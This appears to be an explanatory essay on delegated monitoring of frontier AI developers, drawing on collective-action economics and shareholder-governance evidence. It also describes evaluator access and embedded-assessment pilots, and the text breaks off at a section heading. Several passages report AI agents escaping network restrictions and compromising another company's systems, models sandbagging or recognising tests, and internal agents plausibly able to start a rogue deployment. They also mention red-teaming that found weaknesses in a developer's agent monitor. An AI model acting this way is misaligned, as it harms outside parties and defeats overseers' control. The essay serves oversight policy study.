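# Who monitors frontier AI developers when those affected are too dispersed to do it

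## Why can the people affected not monitor AI developers themselves?

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, so the standard rises as models improve. Only a few companies qualify at any time.

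Those companies' decisions affect billions of people. Some pay for the models or build products on them. Many more deal with a hospital, an employer or a public office that uses a model they never chose. Others have no dealings with the model at all. Between May and July 2026, for example, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of another company, Hugging Face, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?*. The term *affected parties* covers everyone who may gain or lose from a developer's decisions, whether or not they use its products or own any part of it.

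Most people affected by AI developers would be better off if someone competent monitored those developers. A developer decides for itself whether a system is too risky to release, while competing on capability, speed and market position. Monitoring a developer means finding out what it does, comparing that with what it has promised or ought to do, and telling someone who can act on the result. Hardly anyone affected does this. Ignorance and indifference are part of the reason, but another explanation applies even to people who are well informed and care a good deal.

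### The arithmetic of rational apathy

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act on a shared interest, even if all of them would gain and agree on what to do. The benefit reaches everyone in the group, including those who contributed nothing, so each member weighs what they would have to contribute against a small share of the gain. Olson was challenging the common assumption that people with a shared interest will act on it much as one person acts on their own.

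Applied to monitoring, the point fits in two lines. Let v be the loss a person would avoid if some failure at a developer did not happen, Δp the amount by which monitoring lowers the probability of that failure, and c the cost of the monitoring. A self-interested person pays for it only if

v × Δp > c

If N people stand to lose the same amount, the group as a whole gains whenever

N × v × Δp > c

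The two conditions differ by a factor of N. When N is very large, there are many cases in which monitoring is well worth doing but nobody has a reason to do it.

Suppose a failure would cost 100 million people $500 each, for example through fraud or leaked personal data. A $200,000 investigation would lower the probability of the failure by one percentage point. The expected benefit is $5 per person and $500 million in total, which is 2,500 times the cost. But nobody pays for the investigation, because each person would be spending $200,000 to gain $5. This choice is known as *rational apathy*, in which a person declines to monitor because their own share of the benefit is smaller than the cost.

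Splitting the bill would take only a fifth of a cent from each person, but anyone who doesn't pay still gets the $5 if the others do, and a contribution buys nothing if the others don't pay. Governments solve this problem with taxes. Private groups that last tend to rely on what Olson called selective incentives, which reward or penalise individuals according to whether they contributed. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, a dictionary entry that restates the theory, gives the examples of unions that make membership a condition of employment and professional associations that offer their members insurance and journals. Consumers and the unemployed have no such incentives, and he found no major country in which most consumers belong to an organisation that works mainly for them. The people affected by AI developers are in the same position as consumers, because no one can withhold a safer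 AI model from those who didn't contribute.

Anyone with a big enough stake is an exception. On the figures above, a bank or insurer that stood to lose more than $20 million would gain by paying for the whole investigation alone, and everyone else would benefit without paying. Olson described this as the exploitation of the great by the small. But the bank will stop paying once further checks cost it more than they save it, well before the point that would be best for the group, and it will look for the failures that cost banks money. Often the developer itself or its investors have the most money at stake in the developer's conduct, and part of that money depends on a quick release.

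People do organise in large numbers for causes that bring each of them very little, as civil rights and environmental movements have for decades. Olson allowed that altruists might act, and that friends and colleagues can shame one another into contributing, but he thought altruism seldom mattered much in practice. He was probably too pessimistic. The formula applies to people who count only their own losses, but it still gives good reason to expect far less monitoring than the stakes would justify, and to ask who funds the few people who do the work, and why.

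The figure for Δp was also generous, because a member of the public who did find $200,000 would have trouble using it to lower the probability. Many of the facts that bear on safety are confidential, some of them for good reason, and Brundage and colleagues point out that interpreting them takes expert judgement. Money can't immediately buy access to these facts or the expertise to interpret them, so the people affected need someone else to monitor developers for them.

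### How shareholders came to rely on others

The owners of large companies had this problem about a century ago. *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (Means, 1931) reports that the largest stockholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad at the end of 1929 had 0.34 per cent of the stock, and the top twenty together had 2.7 per cent. An ordinary stockholder could skip the annual election, cast a vote that counted for almost nothing, or sign a proxy, which hands the vote to someone else. The existing managers picked the committee that received the proxies, so they could more or less choose their own successors. Even John D. Rockefeller Jr., who had 14.5 per cent of Standard Oil of Indiana, removed its chairman only after an expensive campaign for other stockholders' votes.

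Means developed this work with the lawyer Adolf Berle in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), which made the separation of ownership from control a standard problem in economics. Olson later used the same stockholders as an example of his theory. He added that most attempts to overthrow a management come from people who want the managers' jobs and are therefore not working for a shared benefit. A FindLaw legal guide gives an illustrative example of a shareholder considering a challenge to the board that might benefit the shareholders as a whole. The shareholder's expected gain is $100, and the expected cost is $90,000.

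Shareholders have since handed much of the monitoring to *delegated monitors*, people or bodies that watch a company on behalf of others who cannot do so themselves. Three terms from shareholder monitoring recur in comparisons with AI.

An *institutional investor* is an organisation, such as a pension fund or an index-fund manager, that holds and votes shares for many people. In 2017, such institutions owned about 80 per cent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to figures cited in *ISS and Other Proxy Advisory Firms' Conflicts of Interest* (Daskal, 2021). Their stakes are big enough to matter, but an index fund keeps only a small fraction of any gain its efforts produce.

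A *stewardship code* is a set of principles, usually voluntary, on how institutional investors should oversee the companies they own and report on that oversight. It is meant to make these investors do the monitoring delegated to them.

A *proxy advisor* is a firm that sells shareholders research and recommendations on how to vote. Most institutions found it too expensive to study thousands of companies themselves. *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors* (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026) attributes the industry's growth to that expense and to rules that raised expectations of informed voting. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have more than 90 per cent of the American market.

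The case for delegating is that one investigation on behalf of all 100 million people in the example costs $200,000, while separate investigations by each of them would cost $20 trillion. *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1984) bases a theory of banks on this kind of saving, in which a bank monitors borrowers so that its many depositors don't have to. But a monitor also needs an incentive to do the work properly and report it truthfully, and Diamond includes the cost of providing that incentive in the cost of delegation.

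Delegation alone only moves the problem from the company to the body that monitors it, where it can take several forms. The same formula applies, because each person's share of the benefit from a more honest auditor is tiny and checking the auditor costs money. Economists have proposed formal solutions, some of which depend on penalties or on competition between monitors.

A *conflict of interest* is a financial or personal tie that gives a monitor a reason to report something other than what it found. ISS, for example, advises investors on how to vote at companies, while a separate unit of the firm sells consulting to companies. *Herding* means that many people follow the same source instead of judging for themselves, so they make the same mistakes. The clearest corporate case is *robo-voting*, in which an investor mechanically follows a proxy advisor's recommendation on every item. *Capture*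 occurs when a monitor comes to serve those it watches, or another narrow group, instead of those it acts for. These problems can occur separately. A monitor with a conflict of interest may still report honestly, and investors can herd behind an advisor that has no conflicts.

Frontier AI has its own delegated monitors: outside organisations that test models, auditors that check a developer's claims, and civil-society groups that work mostly from public information. They are new, so there is little evidence of how well they perform. Corporate monitoring is a useful comparison because there are decades of data on it, but the findings may not apply to frontier AI.

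### Where the comparison with shareholders fails

Shareholders have little power, but they can vote, so a monitor that persuades enough of them can get a director removed. Researchers can then count how many votes the monitor's recommendation changed. People affected by AI developers have no vote, and Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that at most laboratories an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything." Estimates of the influence of proxy advisors, which advise shareholders on how to vote, are therefore of little use for predicting how much influence an AI evaluator will have. Evidence on how payment distorts a monitor's reports is more applicable, because a monitor that depends on a client's money can be tempted to slant its reports whether or not anyone votes on what it writes.

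Shareholders also roughly agree on what they want. Daskal writes that an institutional investor has "only one overarching policy of interest", which is a high return. People affected by AI want cheap tools, secure jobs, privacy, faster medical research, protection from catastrophe, and in some cases no frontier AI at all. They lack consensus as well as an incentive to act. Olson treated these as separate problems, and he assumed perfect consensus to show that a lack of incentive alone was enough to stop a group from acting.

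The disagreement matters for delegation because a monitor has to know what to look for. Economists who study companies run for everyone they affect have found the same difficulty. Tirole (2001), in *Corporate Governance*, found that such companies run into deadlock and leave their managers without a clear mission. Magill, Quinzii and Rochet (2015), in *A Theory of the Stakeholder Corporation*, are more hopeful. They argue that competitive firms invest too little in preventing certain risks and would do better if they maximised the combined welfare of shareholders, customers and employees, but their best result holds for a single firm and weakens when there are several firms or people differ. Some failures in monitoring AI are therefore easier to recognise than others. Everyone would agree that an auditor has failed if it leaves out a finding because the developer objects, but they may disagree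 about an auditor that spends its whole budget on bioweapons and none on job losses, which some affected parties will call captured and others sensible.

Shareholders also have the share price, which gives even the inattentive a daily, if noisy, measure of how the company is doing. More usefully, when bad management drags the price down, an outsider can buy up the shares, replace the managers and keep much of the gain. A takeover turns a scattered group into one owner for whom v × Δp does exceed c. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) reports that 143 companies, 28 per cent of the Fortune 500 list of large American firms, lost their independence in the takeover boom of the 1980s. The people exposed to AI risk have no such remedy, because nobody can buy up the expected losses of 100 million strangers. Studies of shareholders may therefore understate the damage that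 a bad monitor can do, since other checks were limiting it at the same time. AI also has no counterpart to the studies that measure a monitor's value by its effect on the share price, because nobody can observe a fall of one percentage point in the probability of a rare disaster.

Shareholders can be apathetic fairly safely because they can sell their shares and can lose no more than the shares are worth. AI customers have a partial equivalent in cancelling a subscription, but bystanders have no such option. Hugging Face, for example, could not have avoided OpenAI's agents by declining to buy OpenAI's products. When a finance scholar argues that poor monitoring is tolerable because investors can diversify or leave, the argument may well be right about investors, but it should not be applied to people who can do neither.

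The law also protects shareholders. Berle and Means, quoted by Ma and Shleifer, called it "the only enforceable safeguard which a security owner really has." Directors owe their company legal duties, and courts and securities regulators support the monitors. People affected by AI can sue after some kinds of harm and can vote for a government that regulates AI, but a developer's managers generally owe them no duty of loyalty. British company law goes some way towards such a duty by listing interests for directors to consider, including the environment. Yet *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the conflict between competing stakeholders as unresolved. Some developers have added structures of their own. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust provides some oversight from outside the board, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)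 treats it as an exception among companies, most of which document no independent check on safety decisions. Corporate monitors have failed even with the support of courts and mandatory disclosure. An AI monitor that depends on a developer's goodwill for access is in a weaker position, and there is little reason to expect it to resist the same pressures better.

Corporate evidence on herding may exaggerate the danger for AI, to the extent that herding is caused by workload. ISS covers about 45,000 shareholder meetings a year, by its own count, and its clients may hold stock in thousands of companies. Much of the pressure to robo-vote comes from that volume. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so a funder or regulator could plausibly read every evaluation of them closely. The corporate evidence would not exaggerate the danger, however, if the cause were a shortage of evaluators with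 the skill and access to form a second opinion.

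## Who monitors the developers now, and what are they shown?

Anyone can test a model once its developer has released it. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that most outside assessments relied on public information and public products. Testing a model before release, or looking at how a company uses it internally, requires the developer's permission, which few organisations get.

### The organisations that do the work

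A *third-party evaluator* is an outside organisation that tests AI models or a developer's safeguards and reports what it finds. The most prominent is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI agents can carry out long tasks alone, speed up AI research or escape their developers' control. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on particular models, starting with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. METR worked with the developer on twelve. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which anyone can download and run, so METR didn't need permission. None of the fifteen covers a Google model, although Google took part in a wider METR study in early 2026.

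Apollo Research tests for *scheming*, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. In July 2026, it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, investigates incidents and builds tools for analysing how models behave. SecureBio works on biological risks. Its Virology Capabilities Test uses questions about practical problems in virus research to gauge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

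An *AI auditor* is an outside organisation that uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a standard. An evaluator might test whether a model can write malicious code, while an auditor would check whether the company does what it promises in its safety policy. The profession barely exists yet. AVERI, the institute where Miles Brundage works, is trying to build it, and the consulting firm Accenture has begun evaluation work for Anthropic. METR does some of both jobs, testing models and reviewing the risk reports Anthropic writes about itself.

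Governments have evaluators too, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Taxpayers fund them, which is the usual solution when no individual will pay. In its response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, OpenAI listed both, under their earlier names, among the testers it had worked with. But public funding doesn't determine what a developer has to show an institute, and governments change their priorities. Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Judging by its title, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, an April 2026 issue of the newsletter Transformer, is critical of how the work is going.

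### How a test before release works

Until recently, most outside evaluators with special access tested a finished or nearly finished model shortly before its public release. Evaluators first sign a contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts, in which testers promise confidentiality and let the company review their work before they publish it.

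The developer then gives the evaluator access to the model. OpenAI has supplied early *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved partway through training, as well as the version it means to release. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) sent tasks online to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, both of which stayed on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI also supplied the raw *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. It gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, the software that lets the model act as a coding agent, and updated written answers to some questions about risk.

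These extras matter because a model's ordinary answers can mislead a tester. A model that refuses to discuss a virus may still be able to give detailed information about it, so testers in biology and cybersecurity try versions with and without the safeguards. A model may also *sandbag*, or do badly on purpose because it has detected the test, and sometimes the only sign of this is in its chain of thought.

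Next the evaluator runs its own tests. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of software task at which a model succeeds half the time, with length measured as the time a skilled person would need. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's results on tasks of different lengths. The scoring takes judgement, and METR warned that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on choices it had made. OpenAI has also asked specialists to work through biological scenarios of their own, using a version of the model that never refuses, and to score how much it would help an expert and how much a novice.

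Some experiments are too expensive for an outsider to run. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as it could manage, because a malicious user might do the same. It then asked outside assessors to review the method and results, which took them several weeks. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and gave reasons for rejecting others. Assessors in that position can find flaws in the reasoning but have to take most of the data on trust.

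Finally, the evaluator writes up its findings, and OpenAI often puts a summary in the *system card*, the document it publishes with a new model. The developer still decides whether to release the model, and evaluators may have little time to influence that decision. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes them as under pressure from both the pace of AI development and the soaring cost of computing.

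### Risks that arise before release

The main objection to testing a model just before release is that the test may come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares such tests with crash-testing a car. Crash tests make sense because the main danger is to the customer and begins when the customer gets the car. An AI agent could do harm earlier, while its developer is still training it or using it internally. It might sabotage research or copy itself to computers the company doesn't control.

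METR wrote that in January 2025, when the worry was largely hypothetical. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such a test would have come too late to prevent the attack, though it might still have exposed the same tendency in the released model.

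Apollo Research adds that many risks depend as much on the company as on the model. Two developers could run identical models and face very different dangers if one monitors all its internal agents and the other monitors half of them, or if one ignores the alarms. An evaluator who sees only the model can't detect these differences.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which is called *evaluation awareness*. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when they took the user for an employee of an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their chain of thought that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer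 do, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce. Records of a model's real work inside the company would help, but only the developer has them.

Testing before release still has uses. When the fear is that a customer will use a model to make a pathogen, most of the danger starts at release, so a virology test before then comes at the right time. The objections apply to models that misbehave on their own, and to the habit of treating one late test as the main safeguard.

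METR had begun to review AI companies from the inside before anyone pledged to embed outside evaluators. When it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, METR saw internal documents, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) then covered the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and found, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), that such agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. In March 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff also spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Each of these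 exercises was temporary.

### The pledges of September 2026

An *embedded evaluator* is a third-party evaluator whose staff work inside a developer with access to internal systems and people. The idea was only a proposal until 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to it in an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. A slowdown is hard to sustain if each company suspects the others of cheating, so Amodei wanted outsiders to be able to check. Under the commitment, which Gyges (2026) quotes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, every frontier developer would give a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic would start at once, without waiting for the others.

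Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged in the accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That promise is much weaker, because a developer could partner with an evaluator for years and never let it see more than a finished model.

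On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR employees have company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's reason is that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would rather have outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. SecureBio and Accenture are also evaluators for Anthropic, and Hugging Face is in early talks to become one.

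Three weeks later, METR published a "high-access" study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Some people in the field took it seriously enough to call for new regulation. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

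Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and too many ties to the people it is watching, and that any authority it has inside Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. He is right about authority, because Anthropic can expel its evaluators, while a bank can't expel supervisors who work for the state. But he goes too far in concluding that the arrangement can't be a meaningful check. An evaluator whom the company can expel may still learn things that no outsider knew, and the public would learn something from an expulsion. Anthropic seems to accept that governments have a part to play, since it has set itself a target of 15 December 2026 for proposing how they could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence.

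### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, as assessors. Each gets access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to the announcement as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI tailors that access to the question the assessor is working on.

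Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their task as finding out whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. They will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims depend on one another. If OpenAI couldn't detect such reasoning, its failure to notice any subversion would be little evidence that none had occurred. For the first stage, the team will see selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones, along with relevant training data, test results, records of changes made during training, and behaviour flagged by OpenAI's monitors. The team can also talk to researchers who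 know the background.

**Transluce** staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI's offices, starting in early December, assessing the company's own alignment evaluations, the tests OpenAI uses to catch deception, manipulation and *reward hacking* (earning a good score by cheating at the task). According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they will have access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the raw chains of thought. They will also see a selection of the evaluations, many transcripts from past training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. It intends to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

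**METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will sample checkpoints from the run, alerts from OpenAI's monitoring system, and records of what the model did. METR sets its own priorities within that run, and part of its job is to find failures that OpenAI's tests missed. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of the monitoring system. In an earlier three-week exercise, reported in October, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in the system.

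**Goodfire** will place researchers at OpenAI to analyse what happens inside models during training and help debug it. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a delegated monitor's first duty is to people outside the company.

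Critics objected almost at once that Altman had promised more. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seem really able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx says access to employees matters because they tell an evaluator what it has overlooked. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but he notes that OpenAI presented them as keeping its commitments under the Accord and left out Altman's pledge. He thinks this may mean OpenAI is retreating to the weaker promise.

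OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and had chosen those that matter most for assessing key safety claims. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list.

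The critics are right that OpenAI has not done what Altman promised, as Transluce's own description of its access shows. But the case for a first phase with a limited scope is stronger than that suggests. Every pilot except Goodfire's has an outside organisation investigate a specific question about training or internal use, where pre-release tests fall short, and a team with a specific question and the right records may learn more in six weeks than one with staff-level access and no plan. The drawback is that OpenAI helped choose the questions. If the most serious problem lies outside them, the assessors will probably learn of it only if an employee working nearby mentions it, which the rules on conversation make less likely.

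### How deep is this access?

Brundage and colleagues offer a scale for classifying these arrangements. They define *frontier AI auditing* as an outside party rigorously checking whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and evaluating what the company builds and does against the relevant standards. The auditor needs "deep, secure access to non-public information" to do this. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the co-authors, so some of the people proposing more auditing stand to get the work.

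They want audits to cover four categories of risk:

- **Intentional misuse**, such as a criminal using a model for cyberattacks.
- **Unintended behaviour**, such as a model harming someone because it pursues the wrong goal or is unreliable.
- **Information security**, such as the theft of a model or of users' data.
- **Emergent social phenomena**, such as addiction to AI or the encouragement of self-harm.

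OpenAI's pilots deal almost entirely with unintended behaviour, while SecureBio's tests address misuse. None of the four pilots covers model theft or user addiction, and many affected parties would put those risks first.

The proposal also sets out four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which indicate how much to trust an audit's conclusions. At AAL-1, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and an assessment of risk across the whole company. AAL-4, the highest level, requires continuous checking strong enough to rule out any significant deception by the company. In January 2026, the best auditing practice anywhere reached AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues recommended that every frontier developer start at that level and that the leading companies reach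 AAL-2 soon. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

Nobody has published ratings of the embedded teams on this scale, so these are rough estimates. METR's access at Anthropic probably goes beyond AAL-1, since its staff can look things up themselves instead of waiting for the company's answers. However, its November study dealt with one question, and AAL-2 calls for an assessment of the whole company. Transluce's pilot, a short visit covering selected models and tests, is closer to AAL-1. Apollo Research's pilot falls between the two. OpenAI's pilots combined wouldn't reach AAL-2, because good answers to several narrow questions can still leave the overall risk unknown. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging overall risk from such answers, which they call an abstraction error. They also note that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its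 systems, which is a problem for a report on a six-week visit.

By their definition, most of this work isn't auditing, no matter how deep the access is. An audit needs a standard to measure the company against, and OpenAI is right that embedded evaluation doesn't have one yet.

Deep access can still produce weak findings, a point Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes in its title. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, because auditors mainly need people who can explain things. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said in October that results from inconsistent tests can't be compared, and that repeating a test may require access to the model's *weights*, the numbers set during training. Evaluators can also misjudge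 an agent if they test the model without the software around it, since better software may let a weaker model beat a stronger one.

Auditors may find it harder to get enough expertise than to get access. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because a role without one goes unchecked. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research is sending six to OpenAI.

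## Do large investors monitor on behalf of dispersed owners?

Pension funds and fund managers have largely replaced the small stockholders whom Means counted around 1930. *The Agency Problems of Institutional Investors* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Hirst, 2017) describes how their rise concentrated ownership of most public companies again. An institution with 5 per cent of a company has far more reason to watch it than someone with a hundred shares, and it can hire people who know what to look for.

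Index funds seemed especially promising as monitors. An index fund buys every company on a published list and keeps the shares for as long as the company stays on it. It can't sell its shares in a badly run company, so its supporters expected it to press for improvements instead.

### What a fund manager earns from monitoring

Suppose an index fund holds $5 billion of a company's shares, and monitoring would raise the company's value by 1 per cent. The fund's clients gain $50 million. The manager charges 0.05 per cent a year on the assets it looks after, so its own income rises by $25,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for one analyst.

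An individual with $10,000 in the same company would gain $100, so pooling the shares makes the reward for monitoring 250 times bigger. But the manager pays the whole cost of monitoring and collects $1 a year for every $2,000 it makes for its clients.

Bebchuk and colleagues state the problem generally. Let C be the cost of some monitoring, ΔV the amount it adds to the fund's holdings, and α the fraction of that gain that the manager eventually collects in fees. The clients want the work done whenever C is less than ΔV. The manager wants to do it only when C is less than α × ΔV, so nobody does the work if

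α × ΔV < C < ΔV

In their own example, monitoring adds $1 million to the value of a $1 billion holding. The present value of the manager's extra fees, including those from future years, is 0.5 per cent of that gain, so the manager would spend no more than $5,000 on monitoring. On the same assumption, the manager of the $5 billion holding would spend up to $250,000 to earn its clients $50 million. Counting future fees justifies more spending than counting one year's fees alone, but managers would still forgo a great deal of worthwhile monitoring.

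Competition between index funds doesn't encourage monitoring, because funds that track the same index own the same company. If one manager pays to improve it, all of them report the same higher return, so that manager has nothing extra to show clients. If the manager raises fees to cover the cost, clients can move to a cheaper fund and keep the benefit. Olson's problem therefore recurs among the clients of the institutions that were meant to solve it. They would all be better off if every fund paid for monitoring, but each does better still in a fund that doesn't.

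Staffing in 2016 fitted this prediction. According to figures cited by Bebchuk and colleagues, Vanguard had about 15 people to handle voting and engagement at 13,000 companies, BlackRock had 24 for 14,000, and State Street had fewer than ten for 9,000. That is less than one person's working day per company each year. The teams have grown since then, but even a team ten times as large would have only a few days a year for each company.

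Bebchuk and Hirst's *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* concludes that index fund managers have strong incentives to be too deferential to company executives, as well as to spend too little on monitoring. Dorothy Lund, a law professor, went further in *The Case Against Passive Shareholder Voting* (2018). She argued that funds with no reason to study a company will vote by crude general rules, which dilutes the votes of investors who have studied it, and that lawmakers should consider restricting the funds' right to vote.

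### Do index funds monitor anyway?

Defenders of index funds accept the fee arithmetic for one company but argue that the funds still have reasons to monitor. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, in *Index Funds and Corporate Governance* (2020), argued that a manager that works out a good policy on executive pay can apply it at thousands of companies, so the cost should be compared with the gain across the whole portfolio. Jill Fisch, Assaf Hamdani and Steven Davidoff Solomon, in *The New Titans of Wall Street* (2019), answered the point about competition by arguing that index funds also compete with managers who pick stocks and can avoid badly run companies. Index funds therefore have some interest in making the whole index perform well.

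Fees may also be a stronger incentive than the example suggests. Jonathan and Katharina Lewellen estimated in 2022 that the average institution gained about $129,000 a year in fees when one of its holdings rose by 1 per cent, including fees on the new money that good performance attracts. Index funds attract less new money this way because their direct rivals perform equally well.

Voting power and reputation also affect whether large investors monitor companies. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about a quarter of the votes at large American companies, so they can't claim, as a small shareholder can, that their votes make no difference. Clients, journalists and politicians also notice how they vote, which gives the three firms a reason to look diligent, but sometimes also a reason to stay out of a controversy.

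The evidence on voting is mixed. Peter Iliev and Michelle Lowry, in *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?* (2015), compared the votes of American mutual funds with the recommendations of ISS. More than a quarter of the funds followed ISS almost completely, while others gave its advice little weight. The funds that voted independently tended to be those with more to gain from it, such as funds in large families that could share the cost of research. Incentives explain which funds vote independently, as Bebchuk and colleagues would expect, but some institutions have enough incentive to do so.

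Studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether index funds monitor the companies they own. *Passive Investors, Not Passive Owners* (Ian Appel, Todd Gormley and Donald Keim, 2016) compared American companies of similar size on either side of the cutoff between two Russell indexes. Companies at the top of the smaller-company index attract much more index money than nearly identical ones at the bottom of the larger-company index. The companies with more index money had more independent directors, fewer defences against takeovers and more equal voting rights. *Do Index Funds Monitor?* (Davidson Heath and colleagues, 2022), which also used changes in index membership, found that index funds sided with management on contentious votes more often than stock-picking funds did. It found no sign that they made up for this through effective private engagement. As index ownership rose, boards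 became less independent and executive pay followed performance less closely.

The later study is more convincing on monitoring because it looked at how the funds voted as well as what happened to the companies, and because other researchers have disputed how the earlier work selected companies near the dividing line. But large index managers can change companies when they choose to. In 2017 the three biggest began pressing boards to appoint more women. *The Big Three and Board Gender Diversity* (Gormley et al., 2023) estimated that the campaigns led companies to add at least two and a half times as many female directors in 2019 as in 2016.

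That demand took little work to make, because the women on a board are easy to count and the same letter could go to every company. Economies of scale are much weaker when the monitor has to find out something specific to one company, such as whether a bank understands its loans or whether an AI developer's security works. In these cases, index funds usually wait for someone else to do the research. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a hedge fund that owned about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil, ran a campaign for new directors and won three seats because the big index managers voted for its candidates.

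Large managers have lately become less dependent on outside advice. Jones, Vanbastelaer and Grantz (2026), in *The 2026 Proxy Season in Progress*, found that in 2021 executive pay proposals across the Russell 3000, an index of American companies, received 27.7 percentage points less support when a proxy advisor recommended voting against them. By 2026 the difference had fallen to 19.8 points. They attribute the decline partly to political pressure on the advisors and partly to managers building their own voting policies. *Staying Alive*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues instead that the influence of the advisor ISS often grew between 2025 and 2026. Both may be right, since they cover different periods. Neither can separate votes that followed the advice from votes that would have gone the same way without it. An in-house policy may also be no better researched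 than the robo-voting it replaced.

### Can a stewardship code make investors do the work?

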